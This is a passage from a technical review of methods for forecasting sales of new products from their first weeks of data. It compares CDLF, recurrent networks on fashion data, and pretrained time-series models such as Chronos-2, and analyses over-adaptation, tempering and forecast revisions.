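In the second study, Zhou and colleagues forecast how many "likes" AI language models would receive each day on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They chose 12 models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek, and found 44 periods when one of them was on the site's trending list. They kept the 24 periods that lasted at least ten days. Every method used data from the first five days of a period to forecast the next five. The errors below are on a logarithmic scale.

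| Method | Average error | Distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| CDLF | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| CDLF without the models' attributes | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| CDLF without reference products | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive ensemble of Guo and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Bayesian nonparametric model | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Ensemble of Bass curves | 0.58 | 0.47 |

An error of 0.38 means the forecast was typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.46, compared with 1.57 for the ensemble. CDLF also predicted the height of the peak more accurately, missing by 55 likes a day on average, while the ensemble missed by 70. Its ranges were less impressive than on the Intel data. Its distribution score was 87% of its average error, compared with 84% for the ensemble, so CDLF's advantage came from its central forecasts.

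Removing the reference products raised the error by 13%, and removing the attributes raised it by 5%. The histories of other models were therefore still useful even with five days of data. Zhou and colleagues never removed the five days of data, so they didn't measure how much it improved forecasts overall. They do plot one period in which the forecast made after five days has a narrower range and follows the turning points better than the forecast made at the start.

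The sample is too small to draw many more conclusions from. It contains 24 periods from only 12 models, so some models contribute more than one, and the researchers had to split the periods between training and testing. They report no standard errors, and a few unusual periods could account for the difference between 0.38 and 0.40.

The sample also contains only successes, since all 12 models come from well-known organisations and enter the data only once they are trending. The first day of a period may fall months after the model's release, so the forecasts cover renewed bursts of attention as well as launches. The researchers also used information from the future by keeping only periods of at least ten days, because on day five a forecaster wouldn't know whether the model would still be trending on day ten. A retailer who tested forecasts only on products that stayed in the shops all season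 would make the same mistake.

Each five-day prefix has only four informative figures. Zhou and colleagues calculate each day's new likes by subtracting the previous day's total, and they set the first day's figure to zero because it has no previous total. They tested only this prefix length, so their study can't show how CDLF's forecasts change between the first day and the fifth.

The attributes also show how a learned prior can mislead. Before any likes arrive, CDLF forecasts lower and more uncertain popularity for models that users can download only after accepting terms of use. But in this sample, all five restricted models come from Meta or Google, and neither company has an unrestricted one. The effect of the restriction therefore can't be separated from that of the company, and a forecast for a restricted model from another firm would have little support in the data.

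### Fashion sales: Visuelle 2.0

Recurrent networks had already produced striking results on fashion sales four years earlier. *The multi-modal universe of fast-fashion* (Skenderi, Joppi and colleagues, 2022) introduced Visuelle 2.0, a public dataset from the Italian fashion company Nuna Lie. It contains twelve weeks of sales for each of 5,355 products in 110 shops, along with photographs, discounts, stock levels and local weather.

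The test has two tasks, both on the most recent tenth of the product-shop pairs. In the first, a method uses two weeks of sales to forecast the other ten. In the second, it forecasts one week at a time from the two weeks before. The error measure is total absolute error as a percentage of total sales.

| Method | Ten weeks from the first two | One week at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest week | 118% | 102% |
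| Simple exponential smoothing | 111% | 98% |
| Average of the 11 most similar products | 91% | 87% |
| Recurrent network | 35% | 23% |
| Recurrent network with photographs | 32% | 24% |
| Recurrent network with photographs but no sales | 83% | not tested |

The recurrent network is built around a GRU. Before each forecast, an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each input, combines the early sales with the product's other data. The GRU then updates its state and makes a forecast, which becomes an input for the next week. During training, Skenderi and colleagues randomly replaced about half of these forecasts with actual sales, a common way to keep early mistakes from dominating what the network learns.

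Photographs reduced the forecast error by 8% over ten weeks but didn't improve the forecast for the coming week. A photograph can show which older garments a new one resembles, and so how its sales may develop, whereas recent sales are a better guide to next week. Photographs made forecasts based on the average of similar products worse, so the benefit depended on a method that could learn which visual features matter.

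The reported drop in the network's error, from 83% to 32% with two weeks of sales, is hard to reconcile with how few units each shop sold. The average error of 0.36 units was 32% of sales, so each shop sold only about 1.1 units of a product a week. If customers bought independently at exactly that rate, even a forecaster who knew the rate would have an error of about 70% from chance alone.

Fast sellers have smaller percentage errors, but chance alone would produce an error of 32% even for a product known to average six units a week, and 23% for one known to average twelve. Either purchases were much more regular than they would be if customers bought independently, or the network somehow received information about the weeks it was forecasting. Nuna Lie's sales are easier to predict when added up over all its shops, yet the lowest error for forecasts made before launch in the position paper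 by Skenderi and colleagues was 52%. Until someone reproduces and explains the 32%, a retailer shouldn't plan stock around errors that low.

Later research has not settled the question. Avogaro, Capogrosso and colleagues (2025), in *New Fashion Products Performance Forecasting*, searched three databases for work on the subject published from 2020 to 2024. They judged only seven of the 61 records eligible, although their search terms were narrow and included the names of the two Visuelle datasets. They treat forecasting from a few early observations as a separate problem from forecasting before launch. Several of the methods they describe, such as one that uses Google searches for a garment's colour and fabric, only forecast before launch and cannot use the first weeks of sales.

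### A recurrent state on grocery data

The most useful recent comparison is with a network that Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) tested in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*. The network condenses a product's recent history in a shop into a state, then carries the state forward one period at a time, receiving the planned price and promotions at each step. CDLF has no such input, so if a launch promotion ends in week two, its GRU can't distinguish the resulting drop in sales from fading demand.

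The main competitor was LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. For products first sold less than 26 weeks before the forecast, the recurrent model was clearly more accurate on six of nine datasets and clearly less accurate on one. LightGBM was clearly more accurate on six of the nine datasets for products with long histories, and on six for fast sellers.

The gap was larger for products left out of training. The recurrent model's total forecasts for them were within 11% of actual sales, while LightGBM sometimes forecast only two thirds of what the products sold. Much of LightGBM's error came from using each product's identity as an input. The trees could learn that a particular cereal sells well, but that didn't help them forecast a cereal that was not in the training data. Without the identity input, LightGBM lost far less accuracy on new products, but it was still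 less accurate than the recurrent model on four of five datasets. A firm that uses decision trees to forecast new products should therefore try removing this input.

For products already in the training data, averaging the two models' forecasts was the safest choice. The average had the lowest error in 22 of 27 comparisons across datasets and levels of detail, from single products in single shops to the whole chain.

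These results support using a recurrent state for products with short histories, but 26 weeks is much longer than the few weeks a fashion buyer has before reordering. Iyer and Dabbeeru did not test launches with no sales, and six of their nine datasets are product categories from one American grocery chain. They also did not test their network without the step-by-step state, so its advantage over LightGBM may come from other parts of the network.

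## Using pretrained time-series models on short histories

A firm with only a dozen past launches has too little data to train its own recurrent network. It can instead use a pretrained forecasting model, which its developers have trained on a very large number of time series. The forecaster enters the new product's sales so far and gets a forecast without further training. This is called zero-shot forecasting. Each week, the forecaster adds the latest sales to the input and runs the model again.

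### Where the prior comes from

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon model with 120 million parameters. The team trained it on artificial series and on real ones, including electricity use, taxi trips, weather records and Wikipedia page views. For each future week it forecasts 21 quantiles, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, so a firm can use the 80th percentile when it places an order.

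Recent theory interprets this kind of learning from the input as implicit Bayesian inference, according to the review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026). On that view, the training collection is the prior, so the forecast after sales of 180 and 140 depends on what usually followed a similar movement in page views or electricity use, not on the firm's own past launches.

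One version of Google's TimesFM was trained on very little sales data. *In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Das, Faw and colleagues, 2024) lists its training data. Wikipedia page views make up about 98% of the data points, and the only shop sales come from Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador. A model trained this way can pick up weekly cycles and typical trends, but it has no information about how much a new coat usually sells at a particular retailer. The forecaster has to supply that information using sales of comparable products.

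### Supplying comparable products as context

In Chronos-2, the forecaster gives the new product and the comparable products the same group number. The model standardises each series by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then compresses extreme values. It cuts the result into patches, which are short runs of consecutive values. Some layers combine information across the patches of one series, and others, called group attention, combine information across all the series in the group at the same position in time. The model then converts its forecast back into units using the new product's own average and standard deviation.

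If the forecaster enters the full twelve-week histories of past products alongside a new product's two weeks, every series ends at the forecast origin, so the new product's second week lines up with the others' twelfth. This suits products now on sale together, which share the same holidays and weather. To line products up by weeks since launch, the forecaster could enter a past product's first two weeks as history and its later weeks as known future values, which are meant for inputs such as planned promotions. Ansari and colleagues mention new products as a use for grouping but don't test either arrangement on them.

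TimesFM needed extra training before it could use other series. Das and colleagues continued training it on inputs that contained up to 50 related series, with a special marker after each. Without the marker, two rising series placed end to end would look like one series that rises, drops and rises again. To forecast a new product's sales, the forecaster enters the comparable products' histories first and the new product's sales so far last.

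On 18 public datasets, this version's average error was 7% lower than ordinary TimesFM's. The results for short series were mixed. Adding examples cut the error by 41% on monthly tourism data and 14% on quarterly data, but raised it by 6% on yearly data. On CIF 2016, another collection of short series, it raised the error by 48%, and repeating the last value was more accurate than either version. None of these datasets consists of product launches.

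Other methods search for suitable examples automatically. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers several that add related series to the input without changing the model. *Baguan-TS* (2026) selects past windows that resemble the target's recent history, along with the values that followed them. With only two weeks of sales, such a search has almost nothing to match, so a forecaster should choose the comparable products by their attributes.

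### Scaling from two or three points

Standardising each series separately causes a serious problem when histories are very short. With two observations, the higher always becomes +1 and the lower −1, however far apart they are.

| Sales in weeks 1 and 2 | Average | Standard deviation | Standardised values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180, 140 | 160 | 20 | +1, −1 |
| 161, 159 | 160 | 1 | +1, −1 |
| 1,800, 1,400 | 1,600 | 200 | +1, −1 |

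Chronos-2 therefore receives the same input for all three products. If its 80th percentile for that input is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, its 80th-percentile forecasts are 190, 161.5 and 1,900 units. The Bayesian update would give an 80th percentile of about 184 for both of the first two products, because they have the same average and assumed noise.

The width of the forecast range then depends heavily on luck. If a product has a constant sales level and weekly noise of 60 units, the standard deviation of its first two weeks of sales will be below about 5 in one launch in ten and above 70 in another one in ten. After eight weeks, these limits are 36 and 74.

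The scaling also removes the comparable products' sales levels. *GARP-EFM* (2026), which uses Chronos-2 to predict consumers' purchases, notes that this scaling removes differences in level between goods. After scaling, comparable products that averaged 100 units a week are identical to products that averaged 1,000 with the same pattern. If the new product's sales had been 10 units higher in each of its first two weeks, the standardised values would be the same and every forecast would be exactly 10 units higher. The constant-level filter's forecast would rise by only 4.7 units. Chronos-2 therefore has a data weight of 1 for the sales level from the first forecast, however similar the comparable products are to one another.

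A forecaster can take the level from the data-weight formula and only the pattern from the pretrained model. For the invented product, this means multiplying the model's forecasts by 128/160, or 0.8. Dividing all the series by a common number beforehand doesn't help, because the model standardises each one again. Daily sales figures would make this scaling more stable, since two weeks contain 14 of them, but they add up to the same two weekly totals and give little more information about the product's level.

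A short history may also fill only part of a patch. TimesFM's patches hold 32 values, so eight weekly sales totals fill a quarter of one patch and the model pads the rest. It can still produce a forecast when the history is too short, without showing an error message.

### Forecasting from a table

TabPFN is a pretrained model that uses table rows with known answers to predict the answers for new rows. *From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) turns a time series into such a table, with one row per period and columns for the period's number, its place in the calendar and any known influences such as holidays. The method, TabPFN-TS, needs no training on time series, because TabPFN learned from millions of artificial tables.

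TabPFN-TS's forecasts stay within or close to the range of values already observed. Hoo and colleagues found that the model could not continue a straight-line or exponential trend, which they attribute to training tasks whose answers usually lay inside the range of the examples. This is a severe limitation for a product whose sales are still growing. Sales of the invented product B later peaked at 661 units a week, but after four weeks TabPFN-TS would probably forecast little more than the latest weekly figure of 199.

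Including past products in the table could solve this. The forecaster could give each past product one row, with its attributes, its sales in weeks one and two, and its average weekly sales afterwards as the value to predict. This replaces the straight line in the earlier regression on early sales with a pretrained model. Because all the products' sales are in the same columns, differences in level between products remain, and a past product that reached 661 extends the range of possible forecasts. Hoo and colleagues made a separate table for each series, so their results don't show how well this would work. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) updates the model.

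### Tests with little or no history

*RAID* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on new items. It compares eleven methods on nine datasets, mostly retail sales, first with no history for the test items and then with full histories. The table shows the average ranks of six of these methods, where 1 is best.

| Method | No history | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| RAID | 1.3 | 3.9 |
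| LightGBM with item attributes | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Chronos-Small (pretrained) | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Average of all items | 10.7 | 11.0 |

RAID finds similar items from their text descriptions and combines the shapes of their sales histories. It predicts the sales level separately because items with similar descriptions can have very different sales. For example, two versions of Amazon's Echo Dot speaker had almost identical descriptions, but one's weekly sales were 112 times the other's.

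The pretrained models did badly without history partly because Arunkumar and colleagues gave them no item attributes or comparable products. The versions they tested are also older than Chronos-2. The difference between the two columns doesn't measure how much early sales improve a forecast either. On four of the nine datasets, RAID's error was lower without history than with it, which suggests that the two tests are not directly comparable.

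A smaller experiment in the same paper does show that comparable products are useful context. When asked to forecast the sales of Amazon electronics from their descriptions, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash overestimated them by a factor of about 170. When it also had the average weekly sales of five similar products, its median forecast was 0.46 times actual sales. That is roughly the right level, but the model forecast the same number for every week. Newer language models may do better at predicting both the level and the week-to-week changes.

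Longarini, Rongoni and colleagues (2026), in *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories*, tested another way to make up for missing history, using 440 solar installations. They created an artificial production history for each installation from its specifications and past weather, gave it to five pretrained models, and added real output as it arrived. The models then forecast the next 15 days. Chronos-2's average error was 0.54 kilowatt-hours a day per kilowatt of capacity when the researchers added real output, and 0.99 when they added the model's own forecasts instead. TabPFN-TS's errors were 0.51 and 1.03.

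These results show that a pretrained model can use new observations well without retraining. But the errors are averages over a whole year, so they don't show how much the first few weeks helped. The best models had about half the error of Prophet, a conventional forecasting method, but Prophet's forecasts hardly changed when real output arrived. The best models and Prophet also used the actual future weather, which an operator would not know.

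A retailer could copy the idea by adding a few artificial weeks before the real sales, each set to the comparable products' average. With two such weeks, the invented product's series becomes 100, 100, 180 and 140. Its average of 130 is close to the Bayesian estimate of 128, but the model may treat the jump from 100 to 180 as growth. The solar task was also easier because an installation's capacity is known before it opens, unlike a new coat's sales level.

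### Results from longer histories

General benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well a model will forecast the first weeks after launch. In the extended *Chronos-2* paper, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) report that the model beat statistical methods, decision trees, task-specific networks and other pretrained models on a set of 100 forecasting tasks. Sharing information across series raised its skill score, the average percentage improvement over repeating the last seasonal cycle, by 4.1 points. In the 2025 paper, gains were especially large on a benchmark where most tasks have short histories, but "short" there means fewer than 300 observations, a limit equal to almost six years of weekly sales.

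Newer models have mostly been tested on even longer series. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) includes TiRex-2 in an experiment on series with at least 50,000 observations. *$t_0$* (2026) reports that cutting its own model's input to the latest 64 observations raised error by 42% on hourly data but by only 3.7% on daily and less frequent data. That smaller increase is encouraging for a product with two months of daily sales. But 64 weekly figures cover more than a year, and the test did not include shorter inputs.

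Even with 200 observations, pretrained models can wrongly forecast a decline after growth levels off. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, the latest TimesFM, on simulated S-shaped curves that had levelled off at a value near 200. The model's average forecast fell to 128 over the next 48 periods. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast a decline, and the three models' errors were about five to eleven times those of repeating the last seasonal cycle. This matters for new products because the total number of people who have bought a durable product follows the same kind of curve and can never fall. A forecaster should therefore give these models weekly sales instead of cumulative sales, and add up the forecasts afterwards.

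### Overlap with the training data

A pretrained model may have been trained on the same series used to test it. In the 2025 *Chronos-2* comparison, 28% of the benchmark tasks overlapped with the training data of Moirai-2.0 and 8% with that of TimesFM-2.5. Arunkumar and colleagues found that, with full histories, TimesFM was the most accurate method on Favorita's sales and Spanish Wikipedia traffic, but they note that its training data overlap with both. These results may therefore overstate the accuracy a retailer would get on its own groceries.

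Some researchers avoid the problem by collecting new data, as in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). Another way to avoid it is to train only on artificial data, which *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) emphasises as an advantage of TabPFN. A version of Chronos-2 trained this way was only slightly less accurate than the standard one on two of three benchmarks. The simplest solution for a firm is to test models on its own unpublished sales records.

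### Missing product attributes

Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *TMAML*, note that pretrained time-series models generally can't use fixed attributes such as a product's brand or category. Entering an attribute into Chronos-2 as a series with the same value every week doesn't work, because the model subtracts the series' average and is left with zeros. The forecaster can still use attributes to decide which products to put in the group, which Ansari and colleagues suggest for future work.

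Chronos-2 can use planned promotions because they vary from week to week. For sales at Rossmann, a European drugstore chain, including promotions turned a nearly flat forecast into an accurate one. Those stores had long records from which the model could work out the effect of a promotion. A new product with one promoted week has too little history for this, so any estimate of the effect has to come from the other products in the group.

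### Comparisons that are still missing

Zhou and colleagues did not compare CDLF with any pretrained time-series model. The extended *Chronos-2* paper compares its model with many others, but none designed for new products. Arunkumar and colleagues tested forecasting with no history and with full history, but nothing in between. None of these studies shows how well a pretrained model given comparable products as context performs two, four or eight weeks after launch.

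Janssens and colleagues tested short histories on products from Favorita and from Walmart's Californian stores, but they used a network trained specifically to adapt to new series rather than a pretrained model. They did not scale each series separately, because new series are too short for that. On Favorita's products, the network scored 25% to 41% better than the same network with ordinary training, but once a product had some history, using the quantiles of its own past sales worked better than either. On the Walmart products, the network scored 7.4% better than a similar simple method before any sales, about the same with one or two periods of history, and 1.3% better with three.

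A firm should therefore check that a pretrained model beats simple methods, such as the data-weight formula, before relying on it for reorders. The comparison takes little computing time, since Chronos-2 can forecast 100 series in under a second on a mid-range graphics processor.

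## Keeping the forecast from following noise

Over-adaptation means moving the forecast further than the early sales justify. How much this harms the forecast depends on how far the data weight is from the best one. Chronos-2 gives a new product's own sales a data weight of 1 because of how it scales its input. Other methods can come close to 1 by accident, including the data-weight formula when the forecaster supplies the wrong variances.

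### What a wrong weight costs

The best data weight minimises the expected squared error of the estimated sales level:

(1 − w)²τ² + w²σ²/n

For the invented product after two weeks, the expected squared error is 1,600 if the forecaster ignores the sales (w = 0), 847 at the best weight of 0.47, and 1,800 if the forecaster uses only the average sales so far (w = 1). Across many such launches, using that average alone would be less accurate than ignoring the sales.

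Suppose the forecaster believes weekly noise has a standard deviation of 20 when it is actually 60. The formula then gives a weight of 0.89 and a forecast of 153, and the expected squared error is 1,442, which is 70% higher than it would be with the correct standard deviation. The forecaster would also think the typical error was 13 units when it was really 38.

| Weeks of sales | Ignoring the sales | Best weight | Believing the noise is 20 | Using the sales alone |
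|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,108 | 2,368 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 847 | 1,442 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 576 | 803 | 900 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 351 | 425 | 450 |

Over-adaptation adds the most error in the first two weeks. By week eight, using the sales alone produces an error only 28% larger than using the best weight, while ignoring the sales makes the error more than four times as large.

Another way to write the expected squared error is

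lowest possible error + (τ² + σ²/n) × (w − best w)²

After two weeks, a weight that is 0.1 too high or too low adds only 4% to the error, but one that is 0.4 off adds 64%. The forecaster therefore only needs to avoid large mistakes in either direction. A forecaster who believes the noise is 180 when it is really 60 would use a weight of 0.09 and get an error of 1,340, nearly as large as if they had believed it was 20.

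### Where over-adaptation comes from

One way to underestimate the noise in sales is to measure it around a curve fitted afterward to those same sales. A curve with four parameters fitted to twelve weeks of sales absorbs about a third of the noise variance, so the estimated standard deviation would be 49 instead of 60.

Runs of good weeks also cause the forecast to follow noise. If the noise in neighbouring weeks has a correlation of 0.5, the noise variance of a two-week average is 2,700 instead of 1,800. The best weight on early sales then falls from 0.47 to 0.37, and the forecast from 128 to 122. If the correlation halves with each week of separation, eight weeks of sales contain as much information as 3.2 independent weeks, and the best weight is 0.59 instead of 0.78.

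With the right variances, ignoring this correlation would add only 4% to the error after two weeks. Ignoring it does more harm when the forecaster estimates the variances from past products. Because weeks within a run resemble each other, the usual calculation with four weeks of sales for each product would on average put σ² at 2,325 instead of 3,600 and τ² at 2,875 instead of 1,600. The data weight would then be 0.71 and the forecast 143, with an expected squared error about 50% higher than necessary.

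Each extra parameter makes the forecast more sensitive to noise. A straight line through the invented product's first two weeks gives a forecast of 100 for week three. If the true level is constant, the noise variance of this forecast is 18,000, ten times that of the two-week average. With eight weeks of data, the line's forecast still has almost five times the noise variance of the average.

Retuning a method on the new product's own sales has a similar effect. Suppose that after week two the forecaster calculates the gain that would have predicted week two exactly from week one. Sales were 80 units above the starting forecast in week one and 40 above it in week two, so the calculated gain is 0.5, compared with a correct gain of 0.31. Among products that sell 180 units in their first week, noise would make the calculated gain zero or less for 36% and one or more for 21%, so a forecaster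 who retuned this way would often ignore the sales or copy them into the forecast.

Retraining a model on many products at once is less risky, though it may not bring much benefit. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten such models on three large datasets, two of which covered retail sales, with retraining that ranged from weekly to never during a test year. Without retraining, the errors of single-number forecasts rose by less than 5%, and forecasts for a given date usually changed less from week to week. The models' forecast ranges depended more on regular retraining. Exponential smoothing, fitted to each series separately, steadily lost accuracy as retraining became less frequent.

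The models in that test still received each new sales figure, so they could update their forecasts using the same rule. But the series had at least two years of history, and Zanotti didn't retune the models' settings, so the results apply only indirectly to new products.

### Signs in the forecast revisions

A firm can detect over-adaptation by checking how its forecasts for a fixed future week changed as sales arrived. If a forecast uses all available information, its past revisions should not be correlated with later revisions or with the forecast's error (Nordhaus, 1987, *Forecasting Efficiency*). If they were correlated, the forecaster could have predicted part of the next change and made it sooner.

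If the forecaster believes the noise is 20, the invented product's forecast for week twelve rises from 100 to 164 after the first week's sales, then falls to 153 after the second. With the correct value, it rises to 125 and then to 128. A single reversal doesn't prove that the forecaster has understated the noise, because the second revision reverses the first in half of all launches even with the correct value. Believing the noise is 20 raises that share to 65% and gives a correlation of −0.46 between the two revisions. Believing it is 180 gives a correlation of +0.26, because each revision is too small and the next one tends to continue in the same direction.

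A forecaster can use past forecast errors to estimate how much to shrink revisions. Across past launches, the forecaster regresses the week-two error (actual sales minus forecast) on the revision made after week one. For the forecaster who believes the noise is 20, the slope is −0.62, so on average 62% of each revision was excess. Keeping the other 38% reduces the first-week gain from 0.80 to 0.31, the correct value. The slope has a standard error of about 0.19 with forty past launches and 0.40 with nine, so a firm with few launches may be unable to detect even this much over-adaptation.

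Published economic forecasts tend to have the opposite fault. Nordhaus found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, which suggests that the forecasters reacted too slowly. Some may have done so deliberately. One forecaster told him that customers would hate a more accurate forecast if it jumped around (recounted in Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*).

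### What reversals cost

Customers have good reasons to dislike forecasts that keep changing. Revising supply plans can leave a firm with too much stock or force it to pay for rushed production and delivery (*Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability*, 2024). One company's changing forecasts can also increase the swings in demand that its suppliers see (*On Forecast Stability*, 2023).

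Van Belle and colleagues measured the cost in a simulation. A seller orders a perishable product three periods ahead and can change the order twice, at a rising cost. Demand averages 20 units, and two forecasters are equally accurate at every stage. One forecaster's average forecast is off by 4 units, then 2, then 1, always in the same direction. The other's is off by the same amounts but alternates between too high and too low.

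The seller earned 0.8% to 1.2% more with the steadier forecasts when profit margins were high, and 2.1% to 3.5% more when they were low. Waiting for the last forecast and ordering only once removed the difference, but it also reduced profits because late orders cost more.

The simulation shows that reversals cost money when accuracy is equal. It doesn't show that a firm should give up accuracy for stability, because both forecasters made errors that a simple correction would have removed. Repeating each of the steady forecaster's revisions would have brought its average forecast to the right level, and undoing a third of each of the other forecaster's revisions would have done the same for that forecaster.

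### Remedies and their drawbacks

The most direct remedy is to estimate the noise by rerunning the forecasts for past launches and comparing each one with the following week's sales. A forecaster who believes the noise is 20 would expect week-two errors to have a variance of 720, but the actual variance would be about 5,970, eight times as large.

Four weeks of sales from each of nine past products are enough for a usable estimate of σ if the weeks are independent and equally noisy. The 95% range for σ is about 47 to 82, much narrower than the 16 to 91 for τ. If τ is correct, any σ from 47 to 82 gives an expected squared error within 9% of the lowest possible. When good weeks come in runs, the forecaster can instead regress later sales on early sales, leaving a gap of several weeks between the two periods.

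Tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power η below 1, makes every observation count for less:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

If the noise is normal, tempering is the same as dividing σ² by η, so the data weight becomes ηn/(ηn + σ²/τ²). With η at 0.5, two weeks of sales count as one, and the invented product's forecast is 118 instead of 128. With η at two thirds, the weight is 0.37, exactly what it should be when neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5. Tempering also makes an ensemble slower to settle on one past product by chance. In the earlier example with two equally good candidates, one typically had 15 times the other's weight after 16 weeks, but with η at 0.5 it would have about four times.

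Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* why a wrong noise model can require this remedy. They applied a standard regression, which assumes equally noisy observations, to data in which the noise varied. As data accumulated, Bayesian updating favoured increasingly complicated models. They proposed estimating the power from the data, which gave encouraging results.

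A few weeks of one product's sales are unlikely to be enough to choose the power η. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) finds that the power affects predictions in small samples but has no meaningful effect in moderate-to-large ones, and that finding the best power for prediction is an ill-defined problem. A forecaster can instead choose one power for all launches, based on how well it would have worked on past ones.

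A limit on the gain is simpler. The table compares a limit of 0.2 a week with tempering, and the last column shows the drawback for a product that sells 300 units in each of its first two weeks.

| Safeguard | Error if the noise estimate is right | Error if the forecaster believes it is 20 | Forecast after two weeks at 300, with the right noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 847 | 1,442 | 194 |
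| Likelihood to the power 0.5 | 937 | 1,216 | 162 |
| Gain of at most 0.2 | 892 | 892 | 172 |

The limit increases the forecast error by 5% when the noise estimate is right and reduces it by 38% when the estimate is badly wrong. However, it also makes the forecast react even more slowly to a runaway success, so a firm where hits are common should combine the limit with a prior that allows for them.

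Regularisation helps keep extra parameters from following noise by pulling each one toward a standard value. For example, the forecaster could assume that weekly trends among similar products average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 units. The fall of 40 units a week fitted to the first two weeks of sales would then shrink to about half a unit a week. After eight weeks, the forecast would keep 54% of the fitted trend, so a product whose sales really were growing by 30 units a week would have an estimated trend of only about 16.

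Van Belle and colleagues regularise the revisions themselves by training a network to reduce both its forecast errors and the changes between successive forecasts for the same date. On two datasets, this made the forecasts steadier without much loss of accuracy. For a new product, though, the first revisions often should be large, so a penalty chosen for established products could make the forecast adjust too slowly.

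These safeguards also delay the response when demand really changes, so the forecaster needs a rule for recognising a break. Reacting to any week more than two standard deviations from the forecast would cause a false alarm for about 43% of products over a twelve-week season. Requiring two weeks in a row to be at least 1.5 standard deviations off in the same direction reduces this to about 9%. If the forecaster detects a break after eight weeks, they can add the original variance of 1,600 back to the uncertainty about the level, which raises the next gain from 0.09 to 0.35.

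The stricter rule usually takes two or three weeks to detect a 160-unit jump in weekly sales, but about two months to detect an 80-unit jump. A fashion buyer can't wait that long, so a known cause, such as a competitor closing its shops, is a better reason to reset the uncertainty than sales figures alone.

### What CDLF's stability bound covers

Over-adaptation differs from another kind of instability, which arises when a method uses its own forecasts as input, as CDLF does. The theorem with which Zhou and colleagues limit the resulting errors depends on the quantity

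κ = L_P × L_x / (1 − ρ)

L_x is the most the network's state can change when a sales figure changes by one unit. ρ limits how much of an existing error in the state remains after each update, and L_P is the most the next week's forecast distribution can change when the state changes by one unit.

A sampled figure that is one unit off can disturb the state by L_x at first, then by ρL_x, ρ²L_x and so on, for a total of L_x/(1 − ρ). Multiplying by L_P gives κ, the most forecast error that this can cause over all later weeks. Those errors feed back too, so the total is at most 1 + κ + κ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − κ) when κ is below 1. The theorem states that

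largest weekly error ≤ (ε₁ + L_P ε₂/(1 − ρ) + L_P E) / (1 − κ)

where ε₁ is the error in generating one week's distribution, ε₂ is the error in the rule for updating the state, and E is the error in the state at the forecast origin. The division by 1 − κ doubles these errors when κ is 0.5, multiplies them by five at 0.8 and by 100 at 0.99. At 1 or above, the theorem gives no limit.

Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping κ between 0.5 and 0.8. They simulated a simple linear system with normal noise, varying κ from 0.1 to 0.99, and errors grew sharply near 1, which supports an upper limit. They set the lower limit because they argue that a smaller κ may make the network too rigid to learn well, but the simulation didn't test this. Controlling the size of the network's weights can limit ρ and L_x. But L_P describes an ideal network with the lowest possible training loss, so a firm can't calculate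 κ from its own network alone.

A low κ doesn't mean that the network gave the prefix the right weight. Simple exponential smoothing with gain K has L_x = K, ρ = 1 − K and L_P = 1, so κ is 1 for any gain. If its forecast moved by only 0.6 units for each unit change in the state, κ would be 0.6 with a gain of either 0.3 or 0.9, even though the forecast with a gain of 0.9 would follow almost every fluctuation in sales. Exponential smoothing also shows that forecasts can remain well behaved when κ is 1.

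The theorem measures error as the distance from the ideal network's forecasts, not from actual sales. If two lucky products in the training data made even the ideal network forecast too high after strong openings, the bound would not cover that error.

The proof also needs to assume that the two networks' sales draws are paired every week, with high draws in one matching high draws in the other. The error in the state depends on the average gap between the sales figure that CDLF samples and the one that the ideal network receives. The proof replaces this gap with the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest average gap that any pairing of their draws can give. Without the assumed pairing, the actual gap could be larger.

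The theorem fails for independent paths. Two identical normal distributions with a standard deviation of 67 units have a Wasserstein distance of zero, but independent draws from them differ by 76 units on average. With suitably paired draws, the theorem can limit how far CDLF's forecast distribution drifts from the ideal network's, but not how far a single simulated path strays from the product's actual sales.

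### How people react to early sales

Many planners revise forecasts by judgement, and experiments suggest that they don't adjust their reactions enough to the amount of noise. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, asked people to forecast artificial demand series. Some random changes lasted one period and others were permanent. If W is the variance of the permanent changes divided by that of the temporary ones, the best long-run gain is

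2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

This is also the gain that a Kalman filter settles at when the level drifts, such as the 0.28 in the earlier example.

In *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*, Katok and Hyndman (2023) repeated two of the six versions of the experiment online with students at two American universities. The table shows the estimated gains.

| Demand series | Best gain | Original experiment | Texas at Dallas | Michigan |
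|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant level | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Large permanent changes | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

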